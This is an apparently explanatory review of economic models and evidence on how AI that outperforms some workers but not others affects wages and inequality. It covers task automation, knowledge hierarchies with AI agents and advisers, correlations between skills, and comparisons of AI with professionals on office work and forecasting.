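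Acemoglu and Loebbing also qualify a conjecture by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1950 compared automatic machines to slave labour and expected anyone competing with them to face the same economic conditions. In their model, this is true only of workers whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match the machine's. Other workers move to tasks where the machine is relatively worse.

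If the machine in the example drops to $12 an hour, it undercuts the cleaner too, while an hour of the engineer's work still costs $120 to replace. Once automation has reached the simplest tasks, every further step raises the pay of more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones across the whole skill range, and the least skilled do worst. The gap between the top and the bottom can begin to widen earlier, as automation nears the simplest tasks.

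In the model, automation spreads downwards to simpler tasks if the least skilled workers compare better with machines at the most complex tasks than at the simplest, which is plausible when machines are very bad at the complex ones. Otherwise automation can stay in the middle however cheap it gets, or spread upwards. Acemoglu and Loebbing find that the condition for a downward spread holds comfortably when they fit the model to American wages. In their calibrated simulation of AI, inequality rises further.

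In the lower half of the wage distribution, the gap narrows and then widens, as in Benzell and Myers's prediction, but for different reasons. At the support desk, the weaker agent catches up by using the machine, whereas the cleaner catches up with the clerk because the clerk's work has been automated and cleaning is not yet worth automating.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins by contrasting accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Both did a great deal of routine work in 1980, much of which computers later took over. Accounting clerks no longer had to do basic bookkeeping, and the problems that remained needed training. But once computers calculated prices and checked stock, inventory clerks were left with counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do.

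In their model, tasks are ranked by the expertise they require, and a worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks from several levels, and everyone in it must do all the tasks that machines do not, so only workers who can do the most expert remaining task can enter. Every occupation below the top level also includes some generic tasks that need no training and that machines cannot do.

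If machines can do every expert task up to level I on the same scale, a worker with expertise e can enter any occupation up to the higher of e and I, which Autor and Thompson call her effective expertise. Benzell and Myers use the same rule for the quality of a task, so the machine's rank among workers matters again here. But everyone who qualifies for an occupation produces the same amount in it, so automation changes how many people qualify and does not narrow gaps in output between them.

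Suppose that expertise runs from 0 to 1 and that the machines' level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A worker at 0.8 gains, because machines now do more of the supporting tasks in her occupation and nobody new can enter it. A worker at 0.5 loses. Her expertise was scarce, but people can now do her job without it, so newcomers arrive and her pay drops to the generic wage. A worker at 0.2 was already earning the generic wage, which rises a little as the economy becomes more productive. As in the intermediate stage, the machines are better than the weaker workers but not the strongest, and the workers they have just overtaken lose.

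Pay and employment should therefore move in opposite directions. An occupation that loses its expert tasks should gain workers while its pay falls relative to other occupations, and an occupation that loses its inexpert tasks should see relative pay rise and employment fall. Employment falls in the second case because fewer people can do the remaining tasks, not because demand is lacking, since the model assumes that customers buy a lot more when an occupation's output gets cheaper.

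The historical cases fit this prediction. Autor and Thompson estimate that the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while the clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, they estimate that the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while average pay in that job fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Their lecture slides from March 2026 add proofreaders and taxi drivers. The table gives the changes from 1980 to 2018.

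| Occupation | Work that technology removed | Employment | Hourly pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Basic bookkeeping (inexpert) | −31% | +39% |
| Proofreaders | Comparing one copy with another (inexpert) | −60% | +44% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Calculating prices, checking stock records (expert) | +175% | −13% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Knowing the way (expert) | +249% | +16% |
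| Other occupations | | +49% | +20% |

Taxi drivers are the least clear-cut case. Their pay rose, but more slowly than other people's, and most of the growth in their numbers came after 2000. Ride-hailing apps gave them directions but also found them customers and cut waiting times, so higher demand may explain much of that growth.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured how expert each task was by the vocabulary in its description, so that they didn't have to judge it themselves. A word such as "elasticity" is rare in ordinary reading and nearly always belongs to one field, so a task described with many such words probably requires expertise. They took the descriptions from a US government dictionary of occupations published in 1977 and from its successor in 2018, then used a language model to match them by meaning and find which tasks had disappeared, which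 had survived and which were new.

The expertise measure has obvious faults, such as ranking executives too low because descriptions of their work consist of phrases like "prepare plans". Across all occupations, though, it tracks pay reasonably well. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation above the average in expertise paid about 36% more.

When the expertise an occupation requires rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more than it otherwise would have, and its employment by about 5% less. The number of tasks has a separate effect. An occupation that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment, as one would expect from Acemoglu and Restrepo's displacement effect. So automation that removes tasks from an occupation tends to reduce its employment, but can also raise or lower employment by changing who is able to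 do the remaining tasks.

These effects are modest, and the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth between occupations. Because tasks can also disappear for reasons other than automation, such as trade, Autor and Thompson calculate how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had simply lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. That would explain why routine occupations shrank without a consistent fall in pay, which had long puzzled economists.

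Average pay in an occupation also depends on who works in it. If the less qualified accounting clerks left, the average would rise even if everyone else's pay stayed the same. Autor and Thompson's model allows for this. Their estimates suggest that both the mix of workers and individual workers' pay changed, but Autor and Thompson cannot confidently separate the two effects.

### A tool for the weakest worker, or a rival

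A machine that outperforms only the weakest workers can help them or replace them, and its capability alone does not determine which. Suppose a new support agent resolves 2 cases an hour and an experienced one resolves 4. If an AI system only supplies diagnoses, the new agent might resolve 3 while the experienced one still resolves 4. The output gap then narrows from two cases an hour to one, as Benzell and Myers predict.

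Now suppose the system can close cases by itself, also at 3 an hour. If it costs between $27 and $30 an hour, it undercuts the new agent but not the experienced one. If it costs less than $27, it undercuts both, even though the experienced agent is better at the job.

The outcome depends partly on whether the rest of the job still needs a person. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that it always does, because every occupation that machines have overtaken still contains generic tasks. They note that four occupations whose employment collapsed, including telephone operators, do not fit this assumption. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always displaces workers from the task it takes over, and they compete for other tasks instead. It helps them only by making the economy more productive.

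A tool that helps some workers can take work from others. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) considers an AI tool that "levels up" middle-skill workers, improving their work most on simpler tasks and not at all on the most complex one. When tasks can move freely between people, middle-skill workers take work from low-skill workers. High-skill workers lose little work, because the tool does not make anyone much better at the tasks they do. The output of middle-skill workers gets closer to that of high-skill workers, but low-skill workers bear most of the losses.

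The result changes when several average workers cannot replace an excellent one. A surgical patient, for example, needs one surgeon. If AI makes average surgeons nearly as good as the best, they begin to compete with the best, and patients have less reason to pay extra for a top surgeon. A smaller output gap is therefore more likely to narrow the pay gap in surgery than in invoice processing, where an employer can make up for a slow worker by hiring another. Autor thinks the surgery case is closer to what most people have in mind when they expect AI to reduce inequality.

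Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) are more hopeful about automation in *The Turing Transformation*, a reply to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap*. Brynjolfsson had warned that AI built to imitate people would replace workers and weaken their bargaining power. Agrawal and his co-authors argue that the designers' aim matters less than whose skill the machine makes unnecessary. When AI automates a scarce skill, people who have all the other skills for a job can do the whole job. The scarce skill loses its wage premium, more people can compete for better work, and inequality may fall.

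The taxi trade illustrates the argument. Finding the way through a large city used to take long practice, but satellite navigation gave the same ability to anyone with a driving licence. Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks are a similar case. A machine that is better than some workers but still worse than the best would open up an occupation more gradually. For example, a machine that diagnoses better than a nurse but worse than a specialist could let the nurse treat more patients, while the specialist continued to charge for the hard cases.

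The argument assumes that the skills left after automation are common. If AI automates the bookkeeping and leaves the problem-solving, the occupation becomes harder to enter, as happened with accounting clerks. The argument also assumes that licensing rules let newcomers in and that customers want more of the service once it is cheaper. If demand does not grow, newcomers mostly share the existing work with the workers already there.

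The gains also do not go to everyone in the occupation. An experienced inventory clerk who used to earn $14.30 an hour is worse off at $12.43, while someone who came from a job paying $11 is better off. Because the occupation's average wage falls, records of pay by occupation could show only a loss even though some of the lowest-paid people in the economy had gained.

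## A model of firms in which AI has middling knowledge

In most offices, people ask colleagues for help, and experienced staff earn much of their pay by solving problems that others could not. The models so far leave this out. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a model of firms organised around such requests. The AI knows more than some people and less than others, so the model covers the whole intermediate stage. Who gains from the AI depends heavily on whether it can do the work by itself or can only advise.

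### Workers and solvers

Ide and Talamàs start from the economist Luis Garicano's idea of a knowledge hierarchy, in which people in a firm pass the problems they cannot solve to someone who knows more. Each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1 and can attempt one problem a day. Each problem's difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1, which nobody knows beforehand. Someone with knowledge 0.6 solves every problem easier than 0.6, or 60% of them.

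People who fail can ask a "solver", a colleague who spends all her time on such requests. Each request takes a fraction h of her day, whether or not she knows the answer. She cannot write her knowledge down as instructions, so the only way to find out whether she can help is to ask. The number of workers with knowledge z that she can support is

n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

because each worker fails with probability 1 − z, and each failure costs her h of a day. If h is one half and the workers have knowledge 0.6, she can support 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5 of them. With knowledge 0.9 herself, she brings the team's output to 4.5 solved problems a day. The six people working separately would solve 3.9. Workers with knowledge 0.8 fail half as often, so she could support ten.

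Competition between firms therefore makes the less knowledgeable people workers and the more knowledgeable ones solvers. It also pairs the best solvers with the best workers, who need less help, so each solver can help a larger team. Ide and Talamàs illustrate this with an economy in which h is one half and knowledge is uniformly distributed across the population. Everyone with knowledge below 0.76 is a worker, and everyone above it is a solver. If a solved problem is worth $100, the least knowledgeable person, who can solve nothing alone, earns $36 a day, and the most knowledgeable earns $158.

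### Agents and advisers

In the model, AI is a large number of identical systems with the same fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous systems, or agents, can attempt problems and help others, while non-autonomous systems, or advisers, can only help. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant, so there are more systems than people can work with. The leftover agents work alone, so renting an agent costs what it could earn alone. An agent with knowledge 0.425, for example, costs $42.50 a day. Leftover advisers have nothing to do, so advisers are free to use.

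An AI is "basic" if its knowledge is that of a former worker and "advanced" if it is that of a former solver. Solving the model for one AI of each kind, at the levels Ide and Talamàs use, gives these results:

| AI | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 90–10 ratio of wages | Who earns more than without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 | $158 | 2.8 | |
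| Basic agent (0.425) | $27 | $200 | 5.6 | People above 0.61 |
| Basic adviser (0.425) | $43 | $156 | 2.6 | People below 0.77 |
| Advanced agent (0.85) | $43 | $200 | 2.2 | People below 0.63 or above 0.95 |
| Advanced adviser (0.85) | $85 | $124 | 1.1 | People below 0.80 |

### A basic agent

Basic agents are cheap workers, but someone has to handle the problems they cannot solve, so demand for solvers rises. People with knowledge between 0.53 and 0.76, who used to be workers, become solvers. Those between 0.425 and 0.53 work alone. Only people who know less than the AI remain workers.

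The best solvers switch to supporting AI agents. Before the switch, the most knowledgeable person supported about 8.5 workers, each of whom produced $100 a day with her help and cost $81. Now she supports only 3.5 agents, but each costs $42.50, so she earns $200 a day.

The least knowledgeable person used to get help from a solver with knowledge 0.76. He produced $76.40 a day, paid $40.70 for half a day of the solver's time and kept $35.70. That solver now earns more elsewhere, and his new solver has knowledge 0.53. He now produces $53.30 a day and keeps half of it after paying for help. Ide and Talamàs separate these changes into a match effect, the loss from having a worse solver, and a share effect, the gain from paying the solver less. For the least knowledgeable, the match effect is larger than the share effect when the AI is basic, unless the AI's knowledge is close to a solver's.

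People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose from autonomous AI, because they become interchangeable with it. In the example, their pay falls from $58 a day to $42.50, which is what the AI costs. This resembles the displacement effect, but the loss also spreads to people whose work the AI has not taken, because they get worse help. Ide and Talamàs point to a study of investment banks by Beane and Anthony, in which junior analysts lost contact with senior partners who had begun to use AI for work that once involved the juniors. The study is suggestive, but it cannot show that the juniors' pay fell for this reason.

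### An advanced agent

An AI agent with knowledge 0.85 knows more than many former solvers, so people with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85 go back to being workers. AI agents advise everyone with knowledge below about 0.35, and the top 5% of people each use about 13 other agents as workers.

The least knowledgeable person gains this time. Half a day of the AI's help costs $42.50 and lets him produce $85, so he keeps $42.50, up from $35.70 before AI. People with knowledge between 0.63 and 0.95 lose, and most of them used to earn their living by solving other people's problems.

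In this example, the least knowledgeable people are better off than without AI only if the AI's knowledge exceeds 0.71, meaning it knows more than 71% of the population. Wage inequality jumps when an agent with little knowledge arrives and declines as the agent improves, which is the opposite of the direction Benzell and Myers predict. The 90–10 wage ratio is 2.8 before AI, 9.9 with an agent of knowledge 0.2, 5.6 at 0.425, 4.2 at 0.6 and 2.2 at 0.85.

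The most knowledgeable person keeps earning $200 however close the AI comes to her level, because she can still solve the few problems it can't. If the AI reached knowledge 1, there would be no such problems, and her pay would drop to $100, the price of an agent. So the best worker loses when the machine catches up with her, whereas in Benzell and Myers's model that is when inequality starts to widen.

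### An adviser with the same knowledge

A basic adviser knows exactly as much as a basic agent. When the least knowledgeable person consults the adviser, he solves 42.5% of his problems, far fewer than with a human solver, but the advice is free and he keeps the whole $42.50. Advice from the agent would cost him half a day of its time, or $21.25, because the agent could otherwise earn money working on its own. That would leave him with $21.25, less than the $26.65 he earns with a human solver, so he does not use it. The adviser also does not compete with him for routine work.

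The effect is small, however. Only people with knowledge below 0.10 use the basic adviser, since others get better help from people. Average output per person rises by 0.5%. Pay falls by about 1% for the most knowledgeable, who cannot delegate work to an adviser, and by up to 6% for people near the bottom of the solvers' range.

Output is always higher with agents than with equally knowledgeable advisers, because agents that nobody supervises still solve some problems, while advisers with nobody to advise are idle. Suppose there are three AI systems for every person. With basic advisers, the economy produces about $70 per person a day. With basic agents, it produces $204, of which people earn $76 and the owners of the computing power earn $128. When the AI's knowledge is 0.85, output is again far higher with agents, but people earn less on average: $71 with agents and $87 with advisers.

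Ide and Talamàs conclude that limiting AI's autonomy would reduce both inequality and output. Limits in a single region may not even reduce inequality. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an advanced economy that specialises in solving problems and an emerging one that does routine work. In the model, banning autonomous AI only in the emerging economy harms its most knowledgeable people and does little for its lower-skilled workers, presumably because AI agents abroad still compete for the routine work.

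### Two sets of findings

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction to explain why studies of AI seem to disagree. Experiments mostly find that AI helps weaker workers most. In one they cite, by Caplin and colleagues, people judged from photographs whether someone looked older than 21, and AI assistance helped those with lower ability more. But these experiments give people AI as an adviser, while studies of hiring look at what firms do when they can choose how to use it. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements for low-knowledge office jobs fell and those for executives rose. Basic agents would be expected to have this effect, so the experiments and the hiring studies could both be right.

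The model matches the experiments less closely than it appears to. In the model, a person who switches from a human solver to a basic adviser solves fewer problems, and earns more only because the help is free. The experiments measured output, which rose for the weaker workers. In the model, an advanced adviser would also raise their output. A basic one might too if workers could consult it before asking a colleague, but Ide and Talamàs allow only one request for help per problem.

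They also consider the case without the one-request limit, when asking takes none of the worker's time. Everyone who knows less than the adviser then uses it, and their knowledge rises towards its level. This is close to Benzell and Myers's rule that a worker hands over a task whenever the machine does it better. The least knowledgeable still prefer an adviser and the most knowledgeable still prefer an agent, so the explanation of the conflicting studies does not depend on the limit.

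### Abundant computing power

Some results depend on an almost unlimited supply of AI systems. For example, an agent that solves only one problem in ten would cut the pay of the least knowledgeable person from $36 to $9, because each agent costs $10 a day and any good solver can make it productive. This assumes that an agent recognises its own failures and passes them on. A system that gives wrong answers confidently would take much more of the solver's time, so she might well prefer the human worker.

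If computing power were scarce, people would compete for AI systems, and the gains from working with AI would go to the owners of the machines instead of the users. Ide and Talamàs think computing power is better described as abundant, given how fast it has grown.

Another assumption is that problems never run out, so nobody in the model is unemployed. If there were so much computing power that problems became scarce, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would lose their job. A support desk with a fixed number of customers is closer to the case where problems are scarce, at least until lower prices bring in more customers.

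### One scale of knowledge

The model ranks everyone on one scale of knowledge, so a more knowledgeable person can solve everything a less knowledgeable one can. In Benzell and Myers's terms, skills are perfectly correlated. The model therefore also assumes that AI has no strengths that the people ranked above it lack, which is plainly untrue of current systems.

In *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026), Ide and Talamàs model problems that require two kinds of knowledge. The AI is better than people at one kind and worse at the other. It attempts each problem first and refers the ones it can't solve to a person, whose wage equals the share of those problems that she can solve.

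Suppose that out of 100 problems, the AI can solve 40, a worker could solve 20 of the rest, and neither can solve the other 40. The worker succeeds on 20 of the 60 problems referred to her, so her wage is 33% of a solved problem's value. The AI then improves at the kind of knowledge it is worse at. If it learns to solve 10 of her 20 problems and 22 of the 40 that neither could solve, she succeeds on 10 of 28 referrals and her wage rises to 36%. If it learns the same 10 but only 18 of the 40, she succeeds on 10 of 32 and her wage falls to 31%. An AI can therefore take over problems that people used to solve and still raise their pay, if it also takes over enough of the problems they would have failed to solve.

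This is possible only if people cannot fully combine their own knowledge with the AI's partial progress. If they can, they were already solving the problems that the AI newly masters, and improving the AI where it is weak always lowers their pay. But *The Turing Valley* gives everybody the same knowledge, so it covers the level of wages and does not address how AI with uneven abilities affects the gap between stronger and weaker people.

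### Identical systems

Ide and Talamàs assume a single AI because firms can run any model on rented computers and will choose the best. They show that firms can still use a less knowledgeable AI alongside a better one if it needs much less computing power. Firms do use small, cheap models alongside large ones, so basic and advanced agents might well be on the market together. Their economic model does not determine which effect on the least knowledgeable workers would then be stronger.

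Whether an AI counts as basic also depends on where it is used. It takes more knowledge to become a solver where the population is more knowledgeable or communication is better. The same AI could therefore push workers into problem-solving in a rich country and solvers back into routine work in a poor one.

### Which case applies in 2026

Most of the AI systems in use when Ide and Talamàs first wrote could only advise. IESE, the business school where they teach, says the deciding factor is whether people can give an AI a task that takes hours, days or weeks and leave it to finish. By 2026 software developers in particular were delegating work this way, so the agent case has become more relevant. But agents have not replaced advisers everywhere. Legal tools that review documents by themselves, for example, cannot argue a case in court. Ide and Talamàs expect real outcomes to fall between the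 two cases, depending on the average autonomy of AI across sectors.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) offers some evidence on who uses AI agents, based on how users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, have configured them. Better-paid occupations adopt agents more, as one would expect if knowledgeable people use them as workers. The relationship weakens by about two fifths after controlling for whether current AI tools can do an occupation's tasks, and it reverses among occupations whose members typically hold a master's degree or more. GitHub data are also a poor guide to people who work far from software.

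The spread of agents does not show whether they are basic or advanced. If they are basic, the least knowledgeable people lose and wage inequality rises, even though the AI is in the intermediate stage, where Benzell and Myers expect the output gap to narrow. In the model's example, the least knowledgeable start to gain when the AI's knowledge reaches 0.71, a little below the 0.76 at which people become solvers. Whether they gain therefore depends on where AI ranks among the people who do the work.

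## Measurements of workers' skills and of AI against workers

Researchers can measure where an AI system ranks among the people who do a job, and whether workers who are good at one part of the job tend to be good at the rest. Benzell and Myers's prediction depends on both. If workers who are good at one part are not usually good at the rest, a machine that outdoes only the weakest people at a task may help the most productive workers first and widen the output gap.

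### Are the same people good at everything?

Economists have recognised since at least the 1970s that a single ranking of workers from weak to strong leaves out important differences. But skill at particular tasks is hard to measure. Researchers need confidential records or long tests, or they have to infer people's skills from the jobs they take. Most therefore estimate correlations between broad categories of skill (cognitive, social and manual), and Benzell and Myers collected these estimates. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that one of two people picked at random is better at both skills, assuming that skills follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

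| Skills compared | Correlation | Chance that one person is better at both |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and verbal | About 0.7 | 75% |
| Cognitive and social | 0.1 to 0.7 | 53% to 75% |
| Cognitive and manual | −0.4 to 0.1 | 37% to 53% |
| Social and manual | −0.6 to −0.4 | 30% to 37% |

Current AI tools mostly do cognitive work, where the correlations between skills are positive. But even when two skills have a correlation of 0.7, in a quarter of pairs of workers each is better at one of them, so the prediction can hold for the average of a workforce and fail for many pairs of workers in it. The prediction looks less likely to hold in jobs that combine social and manual work. In home care, the worker who is better at reassuring a patient is probably worse at lifting him, if care workers resemble the general population in this respect.

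Benzell and Myers used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth to find out whether the correlation differs across the economy. The survey has followed a sample of Americans born in the early 1980s, and it records their scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a college admission test, and the industries and occupations they have worked in. Among the 1,618 people with complete records, the correlation between the two scores is 0.61. It is close to 0.8 in professional and administrative services, food preparation, and cleaning and building services, but only 0.3 to 0.5 in the information sector and legal services. Benzell and Myers found no industry or occupation where it was negative.

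Some of the variation between sectors is probably chance, because the 1,618 people were spread over the whole economy, with few in each sector. In a sample of 50, a true correlation of 0.6 can easily be measured as anything from 0.4 to 0.75. Hiring may also explain some of the variation. If law firms hire anyone whose combined verbal and mathematical score is high enough, a candidate with a mediocre mathematical score needs an excellent verbal one. The two scores will then be less closely correlated among lawyers than among applicants.

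School tests are an imperfect measure of skill at job tasks. People take the SAT before their careers begin, and then get years of practice at only some tasks. A support agent who gets all the hardest faults becomes better at diagnosis, while a colleague who takes the complaints becomes better at calming people down. This specialisation can make skills at work less correlated than test scores. The survey data also leave out everyone who never took the SAT, and both halves of the test measure cognitive skill.

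Luck affects test scores, and the public data give them only in bands of 100 points. Both errors work in the opposite direction, making a correlation look weaker than it is. The data are therefore good evidence that cognitive skills are correlated in the population, but weak evidence about the correlation between skill at any two tasks in a particular job.

### How sorting changes the correlation inside a firm

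Many experiments measure the gap between workers inside a firm, but a firm's workers are not a random sample of the population. Benzell and Myers analyse the consequences with a version of Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which a firm's output is its workers' outputs multiplied together. Suppose two workers have outputs of 0.9 and two have outputs of 0.5. If one firm employs the strong pair and another the weak pair, they produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. Two mixed pairs would produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Strong workers are therefore worth most to firms that already have strong workers, and in the extreme case everyone in a firm produces the same amount.

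If two people produce the same amount, any advantage one has in a skill must be offset by a disadvantage in another. For example, four support agents might have diagnosing and explaining skills of 6 and 4, 4 and 6, 3 and 2, and 2 and 3. Across all four, the correlation between the two skills is 0.43. With Cobb–Douglas output, the first two agents produce 4.9 each and the last two produce 2.4 each, so they sort into a strong firm and a weak one. Within each firm, the correlation is −1 because the better diagnoser is the worse explainer.

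For a large population, Benzell and Myers assume that the logarithm of each skill follows a bell curve with the same spread. The correlation inside every firm is then

corr_firm = −exp(−σ² × (1 − corr_pop) / 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of skill and corr_pop is the correlation between the logarithms in the population. If σ is 0.5, a worker one standard deviation above the middle is about 65% more skilled than the middle worker. With a population correlation of 0.6, the exponent is −0.25 × 0.4 / 2 = −0.05, and the correlation inside the firm is about −0.95.

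The correlation between the two skills in the population barely affects the correlation inside a firm, which would be −0.88 if the population correlation were 0 instead of 0.6. Inside a firm, the product of diagnosing skill and explaining skill is the same for every agent, so an agent who diagnoses twice as well as a colleague explains half as well. On a logarithmic scale this relationship is a straight line, with a correlation of exactly −1. On an ordinary scale it is a curve, so the correlation is slightly closer to zero.

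Almost all of this depends on perfect sorting. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that imperfect sorting would weaken the effect and that random matching would leave the population correlation unchanged. The table shows the cases in between, which follow from the same assumptions, for a population correlation of 0.6. The spread of output and the correlation are both measured on the logarithmic scale.

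| Spread of output inside a firm, as a share of the population's | Correlation of skills inside the firm |
|---|---|
| 100% (random matching) | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | −0.60 |
| 0% (perfect sorting) | −1 |

The correlation turns negative only if sorting removes more than half of the spread in output. With perfect sorting, workers within a firm would not differ in skill, and AI would have no gap to narrow. Researchers running experiments inside firms routinely find a high-output and a low-output half, so sorting in those firms must be incomplete. Firms also have less reason to sort support agents than the O-ring model assumes, because agents handle separate cases and one agent's mistake does not ruin a colleague's work as it might in an operating theatre.

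A negative correlation between workers' skills at the two tasks is also less of a problem for the prediction than it sounds. AI in the intermediate stage helps the more productive half first only if those workers are worse at the task it does. With Cobb–Douglas output, that requires a correlation below minus the ratio of the spread of skill at that task to the spread of skill at the other.

If skill at diagnosing and skill at explaining vary equally, the less productive agents are on average worse at both tasks whenever the correlation between the two skills is above −1. If diagnosing skill varies twice as much as explaining skill, a correlation below −0.5 makes the more productive agents worse at explaining on average. AI that explains would then tend to widen the gap between the more and less productive halves. Benzell and Myers advise researchers to measure the correlation between participants'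 skills, but researchers would also need to measure how widely each skill varies.

### Office work

Benzell and Myers wrote in October 2025 that many AI tools were better than the worst workers but not yet "super-human", meaning better than the best. Checking this for a given task requires comparing AI with a range of people who do that task for a living.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is the broadest comparison of AI with professionals on office work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. One task is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*). Graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

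Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that in September 2025, graders rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than professionals 47.6% of the time on a set of 220 tasks. A typical experienced professional would probably score about the same, so the result fits the description that Benzell and Myers gave a month later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the best model's figure had risen to 84.9% by April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

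AI could score 85% whether or not it has passed the best professionals. A system that always beat the weaker 85% of professionals and always lost to the top 15% would get that score, and it would be in the intermediate stage. A system that beat every professional on 85% of tasks and lost on the rest would get the same score, but it would not be in that stage. To tell them apart, graders would have to rank the professionals against each other too. The score also counts ties in the AI's favour. Still, AI that usually matches people with 14 years' experience is very probably better than most beginners.

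The average also combines very different results. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on slide presentations, 46% on PDF documents and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text. Transformer reported that in software development, graders usually preferred both Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to the human professionals. So AI had passed the typical professional at some kinds of office work while it was still far behind at others.

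An AI model's performance also depends on how users set it up. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more reasoning, more background on the task and more supporting software. An AI model therefore does not have a single capability at a task, although Benzell and Myers's economic model assumes it does.

In July 2026, OpenAI's main comparison of new models on these tasks was with other models and no longer with people. The table in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) uses GDPval-AA, a version by the testing company Artificial Analysis that rates models against each other on the Elo scale used for chess players. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. Under the standard Elo formula, Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, which had matched or beaten professionals on 85% of tasks. Sol would probably do better than GPT-5.5 against professionals, but these ratings don't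 measure whether the best professionals are still ahead.

Newer models are not always better at this work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

GDPval describes each task fully, but real work often comes without a full description. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer with demanding research jobs, so the result does not transfer directly to an accounts department. But it counts against taking GDPval scores as evidence that AI has passed the best people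 at whole jobs.

### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a much sharper comparison, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events and each forecaster answers many questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters. A typical question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' answers.

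Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the professionals. It then scores the bot team against the professional team. A score of zero means they were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. In four tournaments between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored between −8.9 and −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

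Individual bots have remained further behind. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. By the summer only four did, so the best bot ranked above the other six and was at the intermediate stage even among professionals. These individual rankings are noisy, however. In spring, the strongest professional averaged 25.3 points per question and the best bot 20.5, with overlapping margins of error.

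A worker could consult all ten bots instead of one. The median of ten professionals' forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the ten individually, so a bot team that matches that median would probably beat most of the professionals working alone. The team may already be better than a professional who can use it. More bots do not always help. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

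Even within forecasting, how AI compares with professionals depends on the kind of question. In spring 2026 the bot team was ahead of the professionals by 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer, but behind by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 points on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, with only 21 numerical questions. The professionals did better on 64% of all the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were close.

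An AI's rank can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, describes a bot that finished 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, which put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Many of the other entrants probably ranked low because they answered few questions. An employer could therefore think the bot excellent or mediocre, depending on whether they compared it with casual forecasters or regular ones.

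AI's rank in the Cup can also change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer contest and AI had five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best AI scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, while AI systems already did better than the median member of the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters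 on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters.

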